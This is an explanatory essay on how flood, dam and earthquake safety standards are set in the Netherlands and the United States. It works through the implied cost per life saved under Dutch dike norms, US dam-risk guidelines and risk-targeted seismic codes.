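A flood in the Betuwe would do more than ten times as much damage as one in Zutphen, yet Zutphen's optimal standard is three times stricter because its dikes are much cheaper to improve. The most extreme case is the Rhine side of the Gelderse Vallei, where spending €14 million would cut the chance of a €58 billion flood tenfold. Kind's optimum there is about 1 in 160,000.

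Van Dantzig's formula leads to almost the same rule. It sets the optimal flood probability equal to the discount rate times the cost of dividing the risk by e, divided by the damage. Dividing the risk by ten costs ln(10), or 2.30, times as much as dividing it by e. At a discount rate of 5.5%, the optimal return period is therefore 2.30 / 0.055, or about 42, times the ratio of the damage to the cost of a tenfold risk reduction. The full model, which includes fixed costs and repeated heightenings, lowers this multiple only to 38.

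The inputs to the rule are much less certain than the rule itself. Kind sampled 10,000 combinations of costs, growth rates, flood patterns and death rates, and found that the 80% interval for an area's optimal standard typically spans a factor of five. So if the central estimate is 1 in 2,000, the optimal standard could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. Uncertainty about the damage expected in 2050 contributed most to this spread.

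Even so, the ranking of areas held up, and it didn't support the tenfold tightening recommended in 2008. Standards along the Rhine and Meuse were too lenient, while many in the north and southwest were stricter than the economics justified. On the coast of South Holland, Kind's optimum was 1 in 9,300, close to the existing 1 in 10,000. The old and new figures aren't directly comparable, because the old ones were exceedance probabilities, and Kind estimated that actual flood probabilities were two to five times those figures. Applying the same number to flooding would therefore make a standard considerably stricter.

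### Why the economic standards cannot reveal a value of life

Kind's rule shows what happens to the VSL inside the calculation. If D is the damage apart from deaths, N the number of deaths, v the VSL and C the cost of a tenfold cut, then

return period ≈ 38 × (D + v × N) / C.

Anyone who knows the standard, the cost and the damage can solve this for v and recover the value the analysts used. A flood in area 14-3 would kill about 3,100 people. Valued at €7 million each, these deaths make up about 60% of the total damage. Doubling the VSL would move the optimum from 1 in 13,700 to about 1 in 22,000, and halving it would move the optimum to about 1 in 9,500.

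In many areas, changing the VSL would barely affect the standard. Deaths account for about 7% of the damage in the Betuwe, so halving the VSL there would shift the optimum by less than 4%, and rounding to classes would usually hide the difference. Where the economic test sets a section's standard, the evidence on how the Dutch value a life comes from the choice experiments, and the standard shows only that the government was prepared to use the result.

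### The cost per life where individual risk decides

The individual-risk test contains no VSL, so a dike section where this test determines the standard can give a figure that doesn't depend on one. Section 6-6, a 46 km sea dike in the province of Groningen, is a good example because it is long and expensive and protects few people. Cutting its flood probability tenfold costs €307 million. Slootjes and Wagenaar estimate that a flood would affect 4,400 people, kill 16 and do €1.7 billion of economic damage, rising to €3.6 billion by 2050.

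The alert value for this dike would be 1 in 500 on economic grounds. But in the worst neighbourhood, a flood would kill 1.3% of those who stayed, and only 29% of residents are expected to leave in time, so individual risk requires 1 in 1,900. If costs rise in proportion to the logarithm of the safety gained, as the rule of thumb assumes, tightening the alert value from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,900 costs €178 million, or €9.8 million a year at 5.5%.

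The flood probability falls by 0.00147 per year. With the damage expected in 2050, including the allowance for people whose homes flood, this avoids €5.5 million of loss and 0.024 deaths each year. The implied cost per life saved is

(9.8 − 5.5) ÷ 0.024, or about €180 million.

The official calculation raises the value assigned to a death with economic growth, from €6.7 million in 2011 to about €14 million in 2050. Meeting the individual-risk test in Groningen thus costs around thirteen times as much per life saved as the economic test would allow. The cost per life depends on the inputs. A 4% discount rate lowers it to about €70 million, while using the 2011 damage at 5.5% raises it to about €300 million. These figures are averages over the whole step, and the last small improvement before 1 in 1,900 costs over €600 million per life.

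The Dutch government decided that everyone behind a dike should have the same minimum protection. Applying that decision to a long dike in Groningen with few people behind it leads to a cost of €180 million per life, which doesn't mean the government values a life at that amount. The background report also suggests that, where individual risk sets the standard, limiting the consequences of a flood may be better than strengthening the dike. If a better evacuation plan would provide the same minimum protection for less money, the cost of the dike overstates what the government has committed to spend.

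A rough estimate is also possible for one of the hot spots, section 16-2, which protects the western Alblasserwaard. A flood there would kill about 1,900 people, and a tenfold cut in its probability costs €370 million. If the economic test had been the stricter of the first two, Kind's rule would give an optimum of about 1 in 5,700. Making the standard three times stricter than that, to guard against a flood with many deaths, would cost about €28 million per life saved. Starting from the rounded class of 1 in 10,000 instead gives about €60 million. Both figures are in 2050 terms, and they are two to four times the official value of a death. They are well below the cost per life saved in Groningen, where a flood would kill 16 people.

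### Building to the standard

Slootjes and van der Most estimate that if all the dikes comply, the expected yearly loss from floods, including deaths valued in money, will fall by a factor of more than 25, and the chance of a flood killing more than 1,000 people by a factor of almost 50. The minister's letter to parliament of 27 January 2026, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), reports that after ten years of work, 230 km of the 1,400 km of dike that need strengthening meet the standard. Finishing by 2050 means completing about 49 km a year, more than twice the pace so far.

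The programme will cost about €38 billion up to 2050, against a budget of about €29 billion, and according to the letter, costs are rising faster than inflation. That is about €27 million per kilometre over 1,400 km. The calculations behind the standards assumed an average of €5 million per kilometre for a tenfold improvement. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since prices have risen and some dikes need more than a tenfold improvement. But if the real cost of safety has doubled relative to the damage, the economically optimal flood probability has doubled too. The individual-risk limit doesn't depend on cost. In Groningen, doubling the cost of the works would raise the implied cost per life from about €180 million to about €600 million.

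The law requires the government to review the standards every twelve years. The first review found no reason to change most of them but identified 36 sections where a change was worth considering. The Expertise Network (ENW) advised restraint in its *Advies aan DGWB inzake evaluatie normen primaire waterkeringen*. It argued that standards are meant to last for decades, while the assumptions behind them change regularly.

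The minister has since proposed looser limits for several sections:

| Section | Present lower limit | Proposed lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 43-5 and 43-6, along the Waal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 15-3, along the Hollandsche IJssel | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1-1 and 1-2, Schiermonnikoog | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 3-1, dunes of Terschelling | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 5-2, Texel | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

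The limit on individual risk is still 1 in 100,000, but the estimate of how many people a flood would kill has changed. When officials set the standards for the northern islands, they agreed to assume that nobody would leave before a flood. Later studies found enough places to shelter, and new simulations lowered the expected death rates in some other areas. On the Hollandsche IJssel, the storm surge barrier has also become more likely to close when needed.

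On the Waal, the looser limit will save little money soon, because the water authorities have just strengthened those dikes or are doing so now. It will mainly postpone the next round of works. On Schiermonnikoog, by contrast, most of a planned dike project would no longer be needed. Regional administrators asked for a separate, stricter standard for the islands, and the minister refused. According to the letter to parliament, unnecessarily strict standards would take money from dikes that urgently need strengthening. This shows willingness to pay more clearly than the standards do, because it specifies what the country would give up for more safety on the islands.

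The Dutch spend much less on dikes than on water management as a whole. *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports on the review that Co Verdaas, who oversees the national Delta Programme, presented in September 2026. Flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation together cost just over €11 billion a year, or about 1% of GDP, and Verdaas wants this to rise to at least 2%. His plans include new pumps at IJmuiden, at around €2 billion, and more storage in the IJsselmeer, the lake that supplies half the country in dry summers. Even if all €38 billion for the dikes were still to be spent, it would come to about €1.6 billion a year until 2050, or some 0.14% of today's GDP.

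## Dams: the largest possible flood and limits on tolerable risk

Dutch law now sets a probability for each dike, but for more than 75 years American engineers have designed large dams by a rule that contains no probability. Under this rule, a dam whose failure would probably kill people (a high-hazard dam) should survive the probable maximum flood (PMF). Its spillway, the channel that carries surplus water past the dam, has to pass that flood without letting the reservoir rise over the top of the dam. Since the 1990s, federal agencies have added a second kind of rule, which limits the yearly chance of failure and the expected number of deaths. The two kinds of rule can lead to different conclusions about the same dam.

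### From a recorded storm to a design flood

The calculation starts with the probable maximum precipitation (PMP), defined in the United States as the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given duration, area, place and time of year. Meteorologists estimate it from a catalogue of the worst storms on record. According to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), the key ideas come from engineers who planned flood defences in Ohio after a disastrous flood in 1913, and the basic model has not changed since the early 1940s.

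One of the most influential storms in the catalogue struck Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942 and dropped 780 mm of rain in 4.5 hours. The area had no ordinary rain gauges, and the record figure comes from rain collected in a mason jar.

Meteorologists first decide where else such a storm could have happened, a step called transposition. For the Smethport storm, they drew a region about 1,000 miles long, from northern Alabama to central New York. The region stops near the western crest of the Appalachians because they judged that these storms cannot cross the mountains. The National Academies found this plausible but saw no compelling scientific argument for it. For storms shorter than a day, the PMP across much of the eastern United States depends heavily on which side of that boundary a catchment lies.

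The next step is to ask how much rain the same storm would have produced in the moistest air possible. Rainfall can be written as

P = E × q × w × D,

where q is the moisture in the air, w the speed at which the air rises, D the duration and E the efficiency with which moisture turns into rain. Nobody measured w in the old storms. Meteorologists therefore assume that the worst of them already had almost the highest possible E and w, which leaves only the moisture to adjust:

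PMP = observed rain × (highest possible moisture / moisture in the storm).

Suppose a storm dropped 500 mm of rain from air that held 60 mm of water, at a place where the air can hold 75 mm at that time of year. The adjusted depth is 500 × 75/60, or 625 mm. If the catchment being studied is further north, where the air can hold only 69 mm, the depth there is 625 × 69/75, or 575 mm. Analysts cap the first adjustment at a factor of 1.5, a limit for which the National Academies found no clear justification. Mountains require further corrections. Traditionally, meteorologists then draw smooth curves over the largest results for different durations and areas.

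To turn this rain into a flood, hydrologists make cautious assumptions about how wet the soil already is, how high the rivers are, how much snow is on the ground, and where and when the heaviest rain falls (Stedinger, Heath and Thompson 1996, *Risk Analysis for Dam Safety Evaluation*, a study for the Army Corps of Engineers). The result is the PMF, which describes the flow into the reservoir over time. Engineers use it to size the spillway and the flood storage.

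### Why nobody agrees on its probability

Stedinger and colleagues report that the profession has in effect treated the probable maximum flood (PMF) as a zero-risk standard, which it would be if no larger flood were possible. But the PMF is calculated from estimates of probable maximum precipitation (PMP), which depend on a small number of storms and a good deal of judgement, and some storms have exceeded them. The National Academies found no compelling physical or statistical evidence that rainfall has an upper limit.

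Assigning a probability is difficult because rainfall records cover about a century at most, and the storm catalogue is not a random sample, since surveyors tended to go where a flood had killed people or wrecked railways. By the early 1980s, when the government finished its last major dam, there was much less need for such surveys and much less funding for them.

The National Academies cite rough estimates that the yearly chance of exceeding the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, depending on location, catchment size and storm type. For Whittier Narrows Dam in California, the average estimate is about 1 in 21,000, but the uncertainty range spans nearly three orders of magnitude. The chance of exceeding the probable maximum flood (PMF) can differ, because the PMF also depends on assumptions about soil, snow and timing. An appendix to a 1985 report,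 the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Approach to Dam Safety Evaluations*, suggested doing the calculations twice, first treating the PMF as a 1-in-1,000,000 event and then, to be cautious, as a 1-in-10,000 event.

Estimates of the PMF also tend to rise as the record grows. The estimate for each catchment and duration depends on a single storm, so a newly recorded storm that exceeds it raises the estimate. Only a change of method or a correction to old data can lower it. Several recent state studies, for example, left out the smooth curves, which generally produces lower values. An old dam can therefore fall short of the current PMF even if the dam itself has not changed.

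A warmer climate raises the estimates further, because warmer air holds more moisture. Recent research suggests that the most intense one-hour rainfall increases 1.5 to 2 times as much as the moisture does, which the proportional formula above doesn't account for.

### Replacing the maximum with a stated probability

In 2024, the National Academies proposed redefining probable maximum precipitation (PMP) as a depth of rain "with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period, rather than a physical maximum. Climate models detailed enough to simulate individual storms would supply the rare events missing from the record, and each estimate would include a range of uncertainty.

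The committee left the choice of probability to federal and state agencies, because it depends on how much risk society accepts. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, and the committee warned that a limit of 1 in 10,000 for all of them would mean roughly two catastrophic failures a year, which the public would probably not accept. This estimate assumes that every dam is built exactly to the limit and fails whenever a flood exceeds it. On the same assumptions, a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 would mean one failure about every 60 years.

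The estimates in use are decades old, and federal law already calls for new ones. The provision, *Improving probable maximum precipitation estimates*, directs the head of NOAA, the national weather and ocean agency, to consult on a plan for updating them within six years of the report, and at least every ten years after that. NOAA's *Learning from the past* announced one early step, a public library of extreme storms. Mahoney (2026), in *Project Updates*, reported in October that the library had grown to 40 storms and that the first sets of long simulations should be finished by the middle of 2027. NOAA was still setting up the working group to help develop the new definition. The project's funding was due to end in September 2026, four years before the planned completion date, and in December 2025 Mahoney did not know what would replace it.

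### Limits on failure and on expected deaths

The Bureau of Reclamation, which is responsible for 360 storage dams and dikes in the western United States, was already using risk calculations in the mid-1990s. According to the chart in its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), a dam's yearly failure probability should be below 1 in 10,000, and its expected deaths should be below 0.001 per year. But the failure probability never has to be below 1 in 1,000,000.

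| Deaths if the dam fails | Highest failure probability per year | Expected deaths per year at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

The last row follows from the floor of one in a million. Below that probability, the Bureau considers further spending uneconomic, and it does not want very safe dams to compete for money with dams much more likely to fail. Under the guideline, the Bureau therefore tolerates ten times as many expected deaths at a dam that could kill 10,000 people as at one that could kill 100. To compensate, it expects more effort on practicable improvements as the possible death toll rises.

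The 1 in 10,000 figure comes partly from the Bureau's own history. Its Teton Dam in Idaho failed in 1976, when the Bureau's dams and dikes had accumulated a combined 10,300 or so years of operation. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation's Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011), the aim was to do better than that record. A single failure is statistically consistent with a true annual rate anywhere from about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 400,000, but surveys from the 1980s gave a similar rate to the Bureau's for American dams in general, about 1 in 7,000. The Bureau also points out that an average American's yearly risk of dying from any cause is about 90 times higher than 1 in 10,000.

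The Bureau says its basic thresholds match those of the other federal dam agencies, including the Army Corps of Engineers. FERC, which regulates hydropower dams, limits both the probability of failure and the individual risk to the most exposed person to 1 in 10,000 per year. It also limits societal risk to 0.001 expected deaths per year and uses an F-N line, which caps the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths at 0.001/N. If a failure could kill 1,000 people or more and has a probability below 1 in 1,000,000, FERC reviews the dam's benefits and risks case by case.

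A dam can stay within the F-N line and still exceed the other limit on societal risk, the ceiling on expected deaths per year. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, always kills at least ten people when it fails, and has an F-N curve that follows the line exactly up to 1,000 deaths. It would have about 0.0056 expected deaths per year, more than five times the ceiling, because the contributions of small and large accidents add up.

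In 2003, the Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD) also adopted an F-N limit. ANCOLD set the individual-risk limit at 1 in 10,000 for existing dams and 1 in 100,000 for new dams and major enlargements.

The agencies differ in how binding they make these limits. FERC calls a risk above its limits unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, such as when a dam has special benefits to society and cannot feasibly be made safer. The Bureau avoids the word "tolerable" and says only that the justification for action grows as a dam's risk rises above the guideline.

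### One dam on the chart

A hypothetical earth dam could fail in three ways. Engineers break each one down into a chain of events and multiply the probabilities. One of the three is internal erosion, in which seeping water carries soil out of the dam. For this to destroy the dam, the reservoir must reach a critical level (1 in 2 per year), erosion must begin (1 in 500), nothing must trap the moving soil (1 in 2), the channel must grow back to the reservoir (1 in 5) and emergency repairs must fail (1 in 2). The product is 1 in 20,000 per year. At the Bureau, teams of experts generally estimate such probabilities by judgement.

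| Cause of failure | Yearly chance | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal erosion | 1 in 20,000 | 100 | 0.005 |
| Flood over the top | 1 in 100,000 | 60 | 0.0006 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 1,000,000 | 150 | 0.00015 |
| Total | 1 in 16,400 | | 0.00575 |

The total failure probability is within the limit of 1 in 10,000. The individual risk is too, because nobody downstream can be more likely to die in a failure than the dam is to fail. But the expected deaths are almost six times the ceiling. The yearly chance of 100 or more deaths is about 1 in 20,000, which also exceeds the F-N limit of 1 in 100,000 for that many deaths.

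The Bureau's engineers would then ask how much they trust these estimates. If new information could easily change the result, they would investigate first. If they were confident, they would write a "dam safety case", which argues for action based on the dam's design, condition and past behaviour as well as these estimates. They would treat internal erosion at ordinary water levels as more urgent than a threat from a very rare flood. If there was direct evidence that the dam could fail without action, they would treat the erosion as an emergency.

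Suppose a filter, a layer of sand that lets water through but holds back the soil, would cut the chance of failure by internal erosion to 1 in 1,000,000. Expected deaths would fall by about 0.0049 per year, to about 0.00085, and the F-N curve would drop below the line. If the filter's price is $30 million, it costs $1.2 million a year at 4% interest. If a failure would also cause $400 million of damage, the filter avoids about $20,000 of expected damage a year, so the implied cost per life saved is about $240 million. FERC would still normally require the filter or something equally effective, because an owner whose dam is above the limit must reduce the risk regardless of cost.

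This calculation compares yearly costs with yearly deaths, which amounts to discounting future lives at the same rate as money. The National Academies objected to this in 1985. At 10% interest, a society willing to pay $1 million to prevent a death now would pay only $8,519 today to prevent one in 50 years. If future lives count in full, the filter saves 0.49 lives over a century for $30 million, or about $61 million per life.

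### How far below the limit

Meeting the limits is not enough, because the owner must also make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). FERC asks owners to calculate the cost to save a statistical life for each further measure. For this purpose it uses an adjusted figure, which in the usual dam-engineering formula means subtracting the avoided property damage first. Dividing the result by the value of a statistical life (VSL) gives the disproportionality ratio. FERC reproduces ANCOLD's grades for this ratio, restated for a VSL of about $10 million:

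| Justification for the measure | Ratio, for risks just below the limit | Ratio, for risks about 100 times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | below 0.5 | below 0.2 |
| Strong | 1 to 2 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Moderate | 2 to 10 | 1 to 3 |
| Poor | 10 or more | 3 or more |

The printed bands leave small gaps between "very strong" and "strong". The disproportion factors are 10 near the limit and 3 far below it, so an owner close to the limit must accept measures that cost up to about $100 million per life saved. FERC sets no factor but strongly recommends that owners calculate the ratio for every option.

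With its new filter, the hypothetical dam is just below the limit. Sirens and better forecasts would save 0.0003 lives a year if they halved the deaths in a flood that overtops the dam. At $20,000 a year, they would cost $67 million per life saved. The ratio is 6.7, so the justification for adding them is moderate.

Large works rarely do as well. A dam at the limit has 0.001 expected deaths per year, so at a VSL of $10 million, removing all of that risk is worth $10,000 a year. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the owner would be required to spend at most $100,000 a year, which at 4% interest pays for works costing $2.5 million. If only the value of lives is counted, ALARP therefore mostly supports cheap measures such as alarms, drains and monitoring. Most of the expensive safety work has to be justified by the limits themselves, which set no maximum cost per life saved.

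FERC considers good practice and public concern as well as the ratio. Where concern is high, for example because a failure could kill more than 100 people, owners would normally have to bring the risk at least 100 times below the line. Whether the owner can afford the work affects only its timing. The Bureau of Reclamation interprets ALARP more loosely, as an opportunity to pick "low-hanging fruit". It would not, for example, rebuild a whole spillway to lower a dam's failure probability from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 10 million.

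### A spillway upgrade under both rules

FERC notes that the United States has very little information for comparing dam risks between owners. The National Academies' 1985 appendix gives a composite example based on several Bureau of Reclamation studies. A dam from the 1920s has a spillway that can carry 50,000 cubic feet per second (cfs). The flood with a 1 in 100 chance of occurring each year is 20,000 cfs, and the current estimate of the probable maximum flood (PMF) is 120,000 cfs. Modifying the spillway to carry 75,000 cfs would cost $80,000 a year. Rebuilding it and raising the dam to withstand the PMF would cost $200,000 a year.

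The example assumes an exponential curve for the chance that a flood exceeds a flow of q:

p(q) = 0.01 × e^(−(q − 20,000)/s).

If the PMF has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the constant s is about 21,700 and the present spillway would be too small in 1 year in 400. If the chance is 1 in 1,000,000, s is about 10,900 and the spillway would be too small in 1 year in 1,600.

The original analysis left out deaths, on the assumption that everyone would leave in time. Suppose instead that a failure would kill ten people who would have survived the same flood with the dam intact. In the case where the greatest possible damage downstream is $100 million, and rebuilding the dam and losing its services would cost $20 million, the published damage figures give these results:

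| Chance of the PMF | Spillway capacity | Failure probability per year | Extra yearly cost | Yearly damage avoided | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 to 75,000 | 1 in 400 to 1 in 1,260 | $80,000 | $140,000 | below zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 75,000 to 120,000 | 1 in 1,260 to 1 in 10,000 | $120,000 | $45,000 | $11 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50,000 to 75,000 | 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 16,000 | $80,000 | $30,000 less than the cost | $5 million |
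| 1 in 1,000,000 | 75,000 to 120,000 | 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | $120,000 | $5,000 | $185 million |

The PMF rule requires the full 120,000 in either case. Under the risk guidelines, the required capacity depends on the probability of the PMF. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the medium spillway leaves the dam at eight times the limit on failure, and even the largest only just meets it. If it is 1 in 1,000,000, the medium spillway meets the limits, as long as nothing else seriously threatens the dam. The last step then costs more than 18 times a VSL of $10 million, even before adjusting the 1980s prices for inflation, and its justification would be rated poor under ANCOLD's table.

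The same appendix compared the options on property losses alone, using five combinations of downstream damage and rebuilding cost and two possible probabilities for the PMF. Building for the full PMF was cheapest in only two of the ten cases, both of which assumed a PMF probability of 1 in 10,000.

### The case for each rule

Supporters of the PMF can point to this sensitivity. A dam owner and a regulator who disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance of an extreme flood can still agree on a spillway if they accept the same method for calculating the PMF. Stedinger and colleagues add that studies have found that the ranking of possible upgrades depends on which curve the analyst fits to the tail, and they warn that expected values give too little weight to catastrophic losses. The rule also has a good record, and the National Academies call the PMP a successful engineering standard.

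But using the PMF still requires judgement about which storms could have happened where, and it doesn't require anyone to work out what reducing the remaining risk would cost. The 1985 appendix accepted that most people want PMF standards where many lives are at stake, then asked, "But why not a little more or a little less?" It quoted a warning that the concept draws attention towards an "illusion of absolute safety" and away from the need to accept some risk. It added that strict reliance on the PMF can distract engineers and the public from smaller, more likely floods and from structural and foundation problems.

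The risk approach is most useful to an owner with many dams and a limited budget. FERC recalls that regulators in the late 1970s treated a dam that might kill two people the same as one that might kill several thousand. Ranking dams by failure probability and expected deaths lets an agency spend first where it can prevent the most harm. It also shows when erosion or an earthquake is a greater danger than an extreme flood, as at the invented dam. But the estimates are rough, and FERC describes them as "little more than index values". The Bureau uses them alongside other evidence to decide which dams to repair first.

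In practice, FERC accepts either route. It normally treats a dam that fully complies with its engineering guidelines as safe enough for the long term. It will also generally accept a higher risk than those guidelines would produce if the owner can reliably show that the dam meets every tolerable-risk limit and ALARP. To avoid the larger spillway in the example by this second route, the owner would have to convince FERC that the PMF is much rarer than 1 in 10,000.

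## Earthquakes: building codes and the cost per life of strengthening old buildings

American building codes allow an ordinary new building about a 2 in 10,000 chance of collapsing in an earthquake each year. That is twice the flood probability that Dutch law allows at Almere, and twenty times the example target of 1 in 100,000 in the American earthquake standard for nuclear facilities. One building collapse usually kills far fewer people than a breached dike, which may justify some of the difference. But a large earthquake shakes every building in a city at once, and a target set for each building separately doesn't account for that.

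### From a hazard curve to a design force

Seismologists describe the danger at a site with a hazard curve, which gives the yearly chance that shaking exceeds each level. They measure shaking as the acceleration it would cause in a building that sways at a given rate, in units of g, the acceleration of gravity. Building codes state the chance of exceeding a level over 50 years. A 10% chance over 50 years equals a yearly chance of 1 − 0.9^(1/50), or 0.0021, and a return period of 475 years. A 2% chance over 50 years gives a return period of 2,475 years.

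Until the late 1990s American codes used the 475-year level. According to the US Geological Survey's *Different Probability Maps*, this level roughly matched what Californian engineers were already using in the 1970s. In the eastern United States, where large earthquakes are rare but possible, designing to it left buildings with little reserve strength. The code writers moved to the 2,475-year level in 1997. They also allowed engineers to design for two-thirds of that level's shaking, because they judged that a building designed to the code could survive at least 1.5 times its design shaking without collapsing (Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues, *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*, 2007).

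For a low building on firm ground, the sideways force it must resist is then

force = (2/3 × mapped acceleration in g ÷ R) × weight of the building.

R reflects how far the structure can bend without collapsing. If the mapped acceleration is 1.5g and R is 8, a typical value for a flexible steel frame, engineers design for a force of 12.5% of the building's weight. They expect severe shaking to damage the building, perhaps beyond repair, and aim only to keep it from collapsing on the people inside.

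### Computing the chance of collapse

Two buildings designed for the same shaking will not fail at exactly the same level, because workmanship, materials and the details of the ground motion all vary. Luco and colleagues used a fragility curve, like those for dams and dikes, in which a new building has a 10% chance of collapse at the mapped 2,475-year level and a 50% chance at about 2.8 times that level. The yearly chance of collapse is

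P(collapse) = ∫ P(shaking > c) · f(c) dc,

where c is a possible value of the building's capacity and f(c) is its probability density. Dividing the shaking into ranges gives nearly the same answer. The table applies their fragility curve to an invented site where doubling the shaking makes it four times rarer.

| Shaking, as a multiple of the mapped level | Times per 100,000 years | Chance of collapse | Collapses per 100,000 years |
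|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 485 | 0.5% | 2.4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 121 | 4.3% | 5.2 |
| 1 to 2 | 30 | 20% | 6.0 |
| 2 to 4 | 7.6 | 51% | 3.9 |
| Over 4 | 2.5 | 85% | 2.1 |
| Total | | | 19.6 |

The total is about 2 in 10,000 per year, or 1% in 50 years. Nearly 40% of it comes from shaking weaker than the mapped level, so it depends on the shape of the hazard curve as well as its height at the mapped level. Luco and colleagues compared a site in the San Francisco Bay Area with one near Memphis, Tennessee. The mapped values were similar, 1.38g and 1.29g, but the chance of collapse in 50 years was 1.1% at the Bay Area site and 0.7% at the Memphis site. The Bay Area curve is steeper, so shaking somewhat below the mapped level is much more common there.

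They proposed adjusting the map until the chance was 1% everywhere. This raised the Bay Area value to 1.44g and lowered the one near Memphis to 1.04g. They chose 1% because it was about the average that the existing maps produced in the western states, so the target reflects past practice rather than a calculation of what safety is worth. The national model code adopted the 1% target in 2012.

The target doesn't apply close to California's most active faults. There the code caps the mapped value at a severe estimate of the shaking from the largest earthquake engineers expect on the fault. *A Risk-Targeted Alternative to Deterministic Capping of Maximum Considered Earthquake Ground Motion* (Luco, Liu and Rukstales, 2017) calculates that 11 to 12 million people live where the caps apply. The chance of collapse in 50 years is typically 2% to 3% in these places, and as high as 9.5%, or 1 in 500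 per year, along parts of the San Andreas Fault. The original code writers defended the caps partly because the caps avoided drastic changes to how buildings in California were designed. *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (2020) describes two proposals for phasing them out.

### Should Memphis build like California?

Memphis lies near the New Madrid seismic zone, which produced several very large earthquakes in 1811 and 1812 and none of that size since. After the change to the 2,475-year level, the national code required buildings there to be nearly as strong as in parts of California. In 2003 the engineer Tomasello and the geophysicists Seth Stein and Andrew Newman argued that the city should compare costs and benefits before adopting the code. Stein put the risk in the region at a fifth to a tenth of that in San Francisco and Los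 Angeles, according to TerraDaily's *Should Memphis Build For California Style Earthquakes*. Tomasello (2010), in *Building Code Seismic Safety Provisions*, also objected that no building in the county had ever collapsed in an earthquake.

Stein later based his case on satellite measurements, which showed no sign of the ground deformation that would precede another great earthquake. In Scientific American's *Is Money Wasted Preparing for a Major Midwest Quake?*, he called building to Californian codes there "a colossal waste of money".

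The code writers had dropped the 475-year level because it gave too little protection in places like Memphis. Art Frankel, a USGS seismologist who worked on the national maps, also disputed the lower design level that Memphis had allowed after Tomasello's campaign. In *The balance*, a message to a USGS mailing list, Frankel (2008) pointed out that this level was well below the median shaking expected if the 1811–12 earthquakes recurred, and even below the intensities people in Memphis reported in 1843, in an earthquake of only about magnitude 6.

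Much of this disagreement is about how often the ground shakes. Based on the USGS hazard curves, a building near Memphis was about two-thirds as likely to collapse as one at the Bay Area site when their design values were almost equal. That is far from Stein's ratio. The later move to a uniform chance of collapse partly met the objection by cutting the design value near Memphis by about a fifth. The mapped values in the 2015 national provisions were 1.0g for Memphis, 1.5g for San Francisco and 2.0g for Los Angeles.

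Even if both sides agreed on the hazard, a uniform target would not be the most economical. In van Dantzig's formula for dikes, the best failure probability is higher where it costs more to divide the risk by e (about 2.7). To achieve that reduction, a building must be 65% stronger where shaking twice as strong is a quarter as frequent, and 172% stronger where it is half as frequent. The hazard curve is flatter near Memphis than in California, so each unit of added strength reduces the risk less there, which supports Stein and Tomasello's call for a local calculation.

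The result of such a calculation depends mostly on what the added strength costs. It can be cheap in a new building, because the builder has to put up a frame anyway. If the frame accounts for a fifth of the price and needs 10% more material, the whole building costs 2% more. Tomasello gave a much higher figure for houses in Shelby County, which includes Memphis and adopted the national guidelines in 2012. In FOX13's *Proposed earthquake building codes get researchers commissioners shaking*, he said the rules added 10% to 15% because they required wall panels individually designed by an engineer. At the time, an ordinance to ease the rules had passed the second of three readings.

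Suppose the stricter code lowers the yearly chance that a $200,000 house collapses from 4 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. On average 1.5 people are inside, and a collapse kills one occupant in ten. The code therefore prevents an average of $40 of damage and 0.00003 deaths a year. If it adds 1% to the price of the house, it costs $80 a year at 4% interest. After subtracting the avoided damage, the cost per life saved is $1.3 million. With Tomasello's figure of 10% to 15% added to the price, the cost per life saved is $25 million to $39 million.

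### California's hospitals

Strengthening an existing building costs more than building the same strength into a new one, because workers must open finished walls and occupants may have to move out. But old buildings can be many times more likely to collapse than new ones, so the work may still be worthwhile. Few governments have checked whether it is before requiring it. According to STRUCTURE magazine (2019), American retrofit mandates tend to be based on knowing that a defect is dangerous and affordable to repair, and seldom on rigorous cost-benefit analysis.

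California passed its most expensive earthquake mandate after the Northridge earthquake of 1994 damaged 11 hospitals and forced eight to evacuate. The law required hospitals to make their buildings unlikely to collapse by 2008, and able to keep working after a major earthquake by 2030. The legislature extended the first deadline in stages to 2020. Only 65% of hospitals met the collapse requirement around 2025, according to *Navigating California’s HCAI 2030 Seismic Compliance for Hospitals* in the trade publication HCO News.

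The estimated cost also grew. RAND, a research organisation, put it at $41.7 billion in 2002 and at $45 billion to $110 billion in 2006. RAND's *SB1953 and the Challenge of Hospital Seismic Safety in California* (2006) warned that financing could double the total. In 2019, RAND estimated that the state's 418 general hospitals would need $34 billion to $143 billion to meet the 2030 rule. Strengthening existing buildings costs far less than replacing them, which accounts for much of the range. The California Hospital Association, whose members would have to pay, sponsored the 2019 study.

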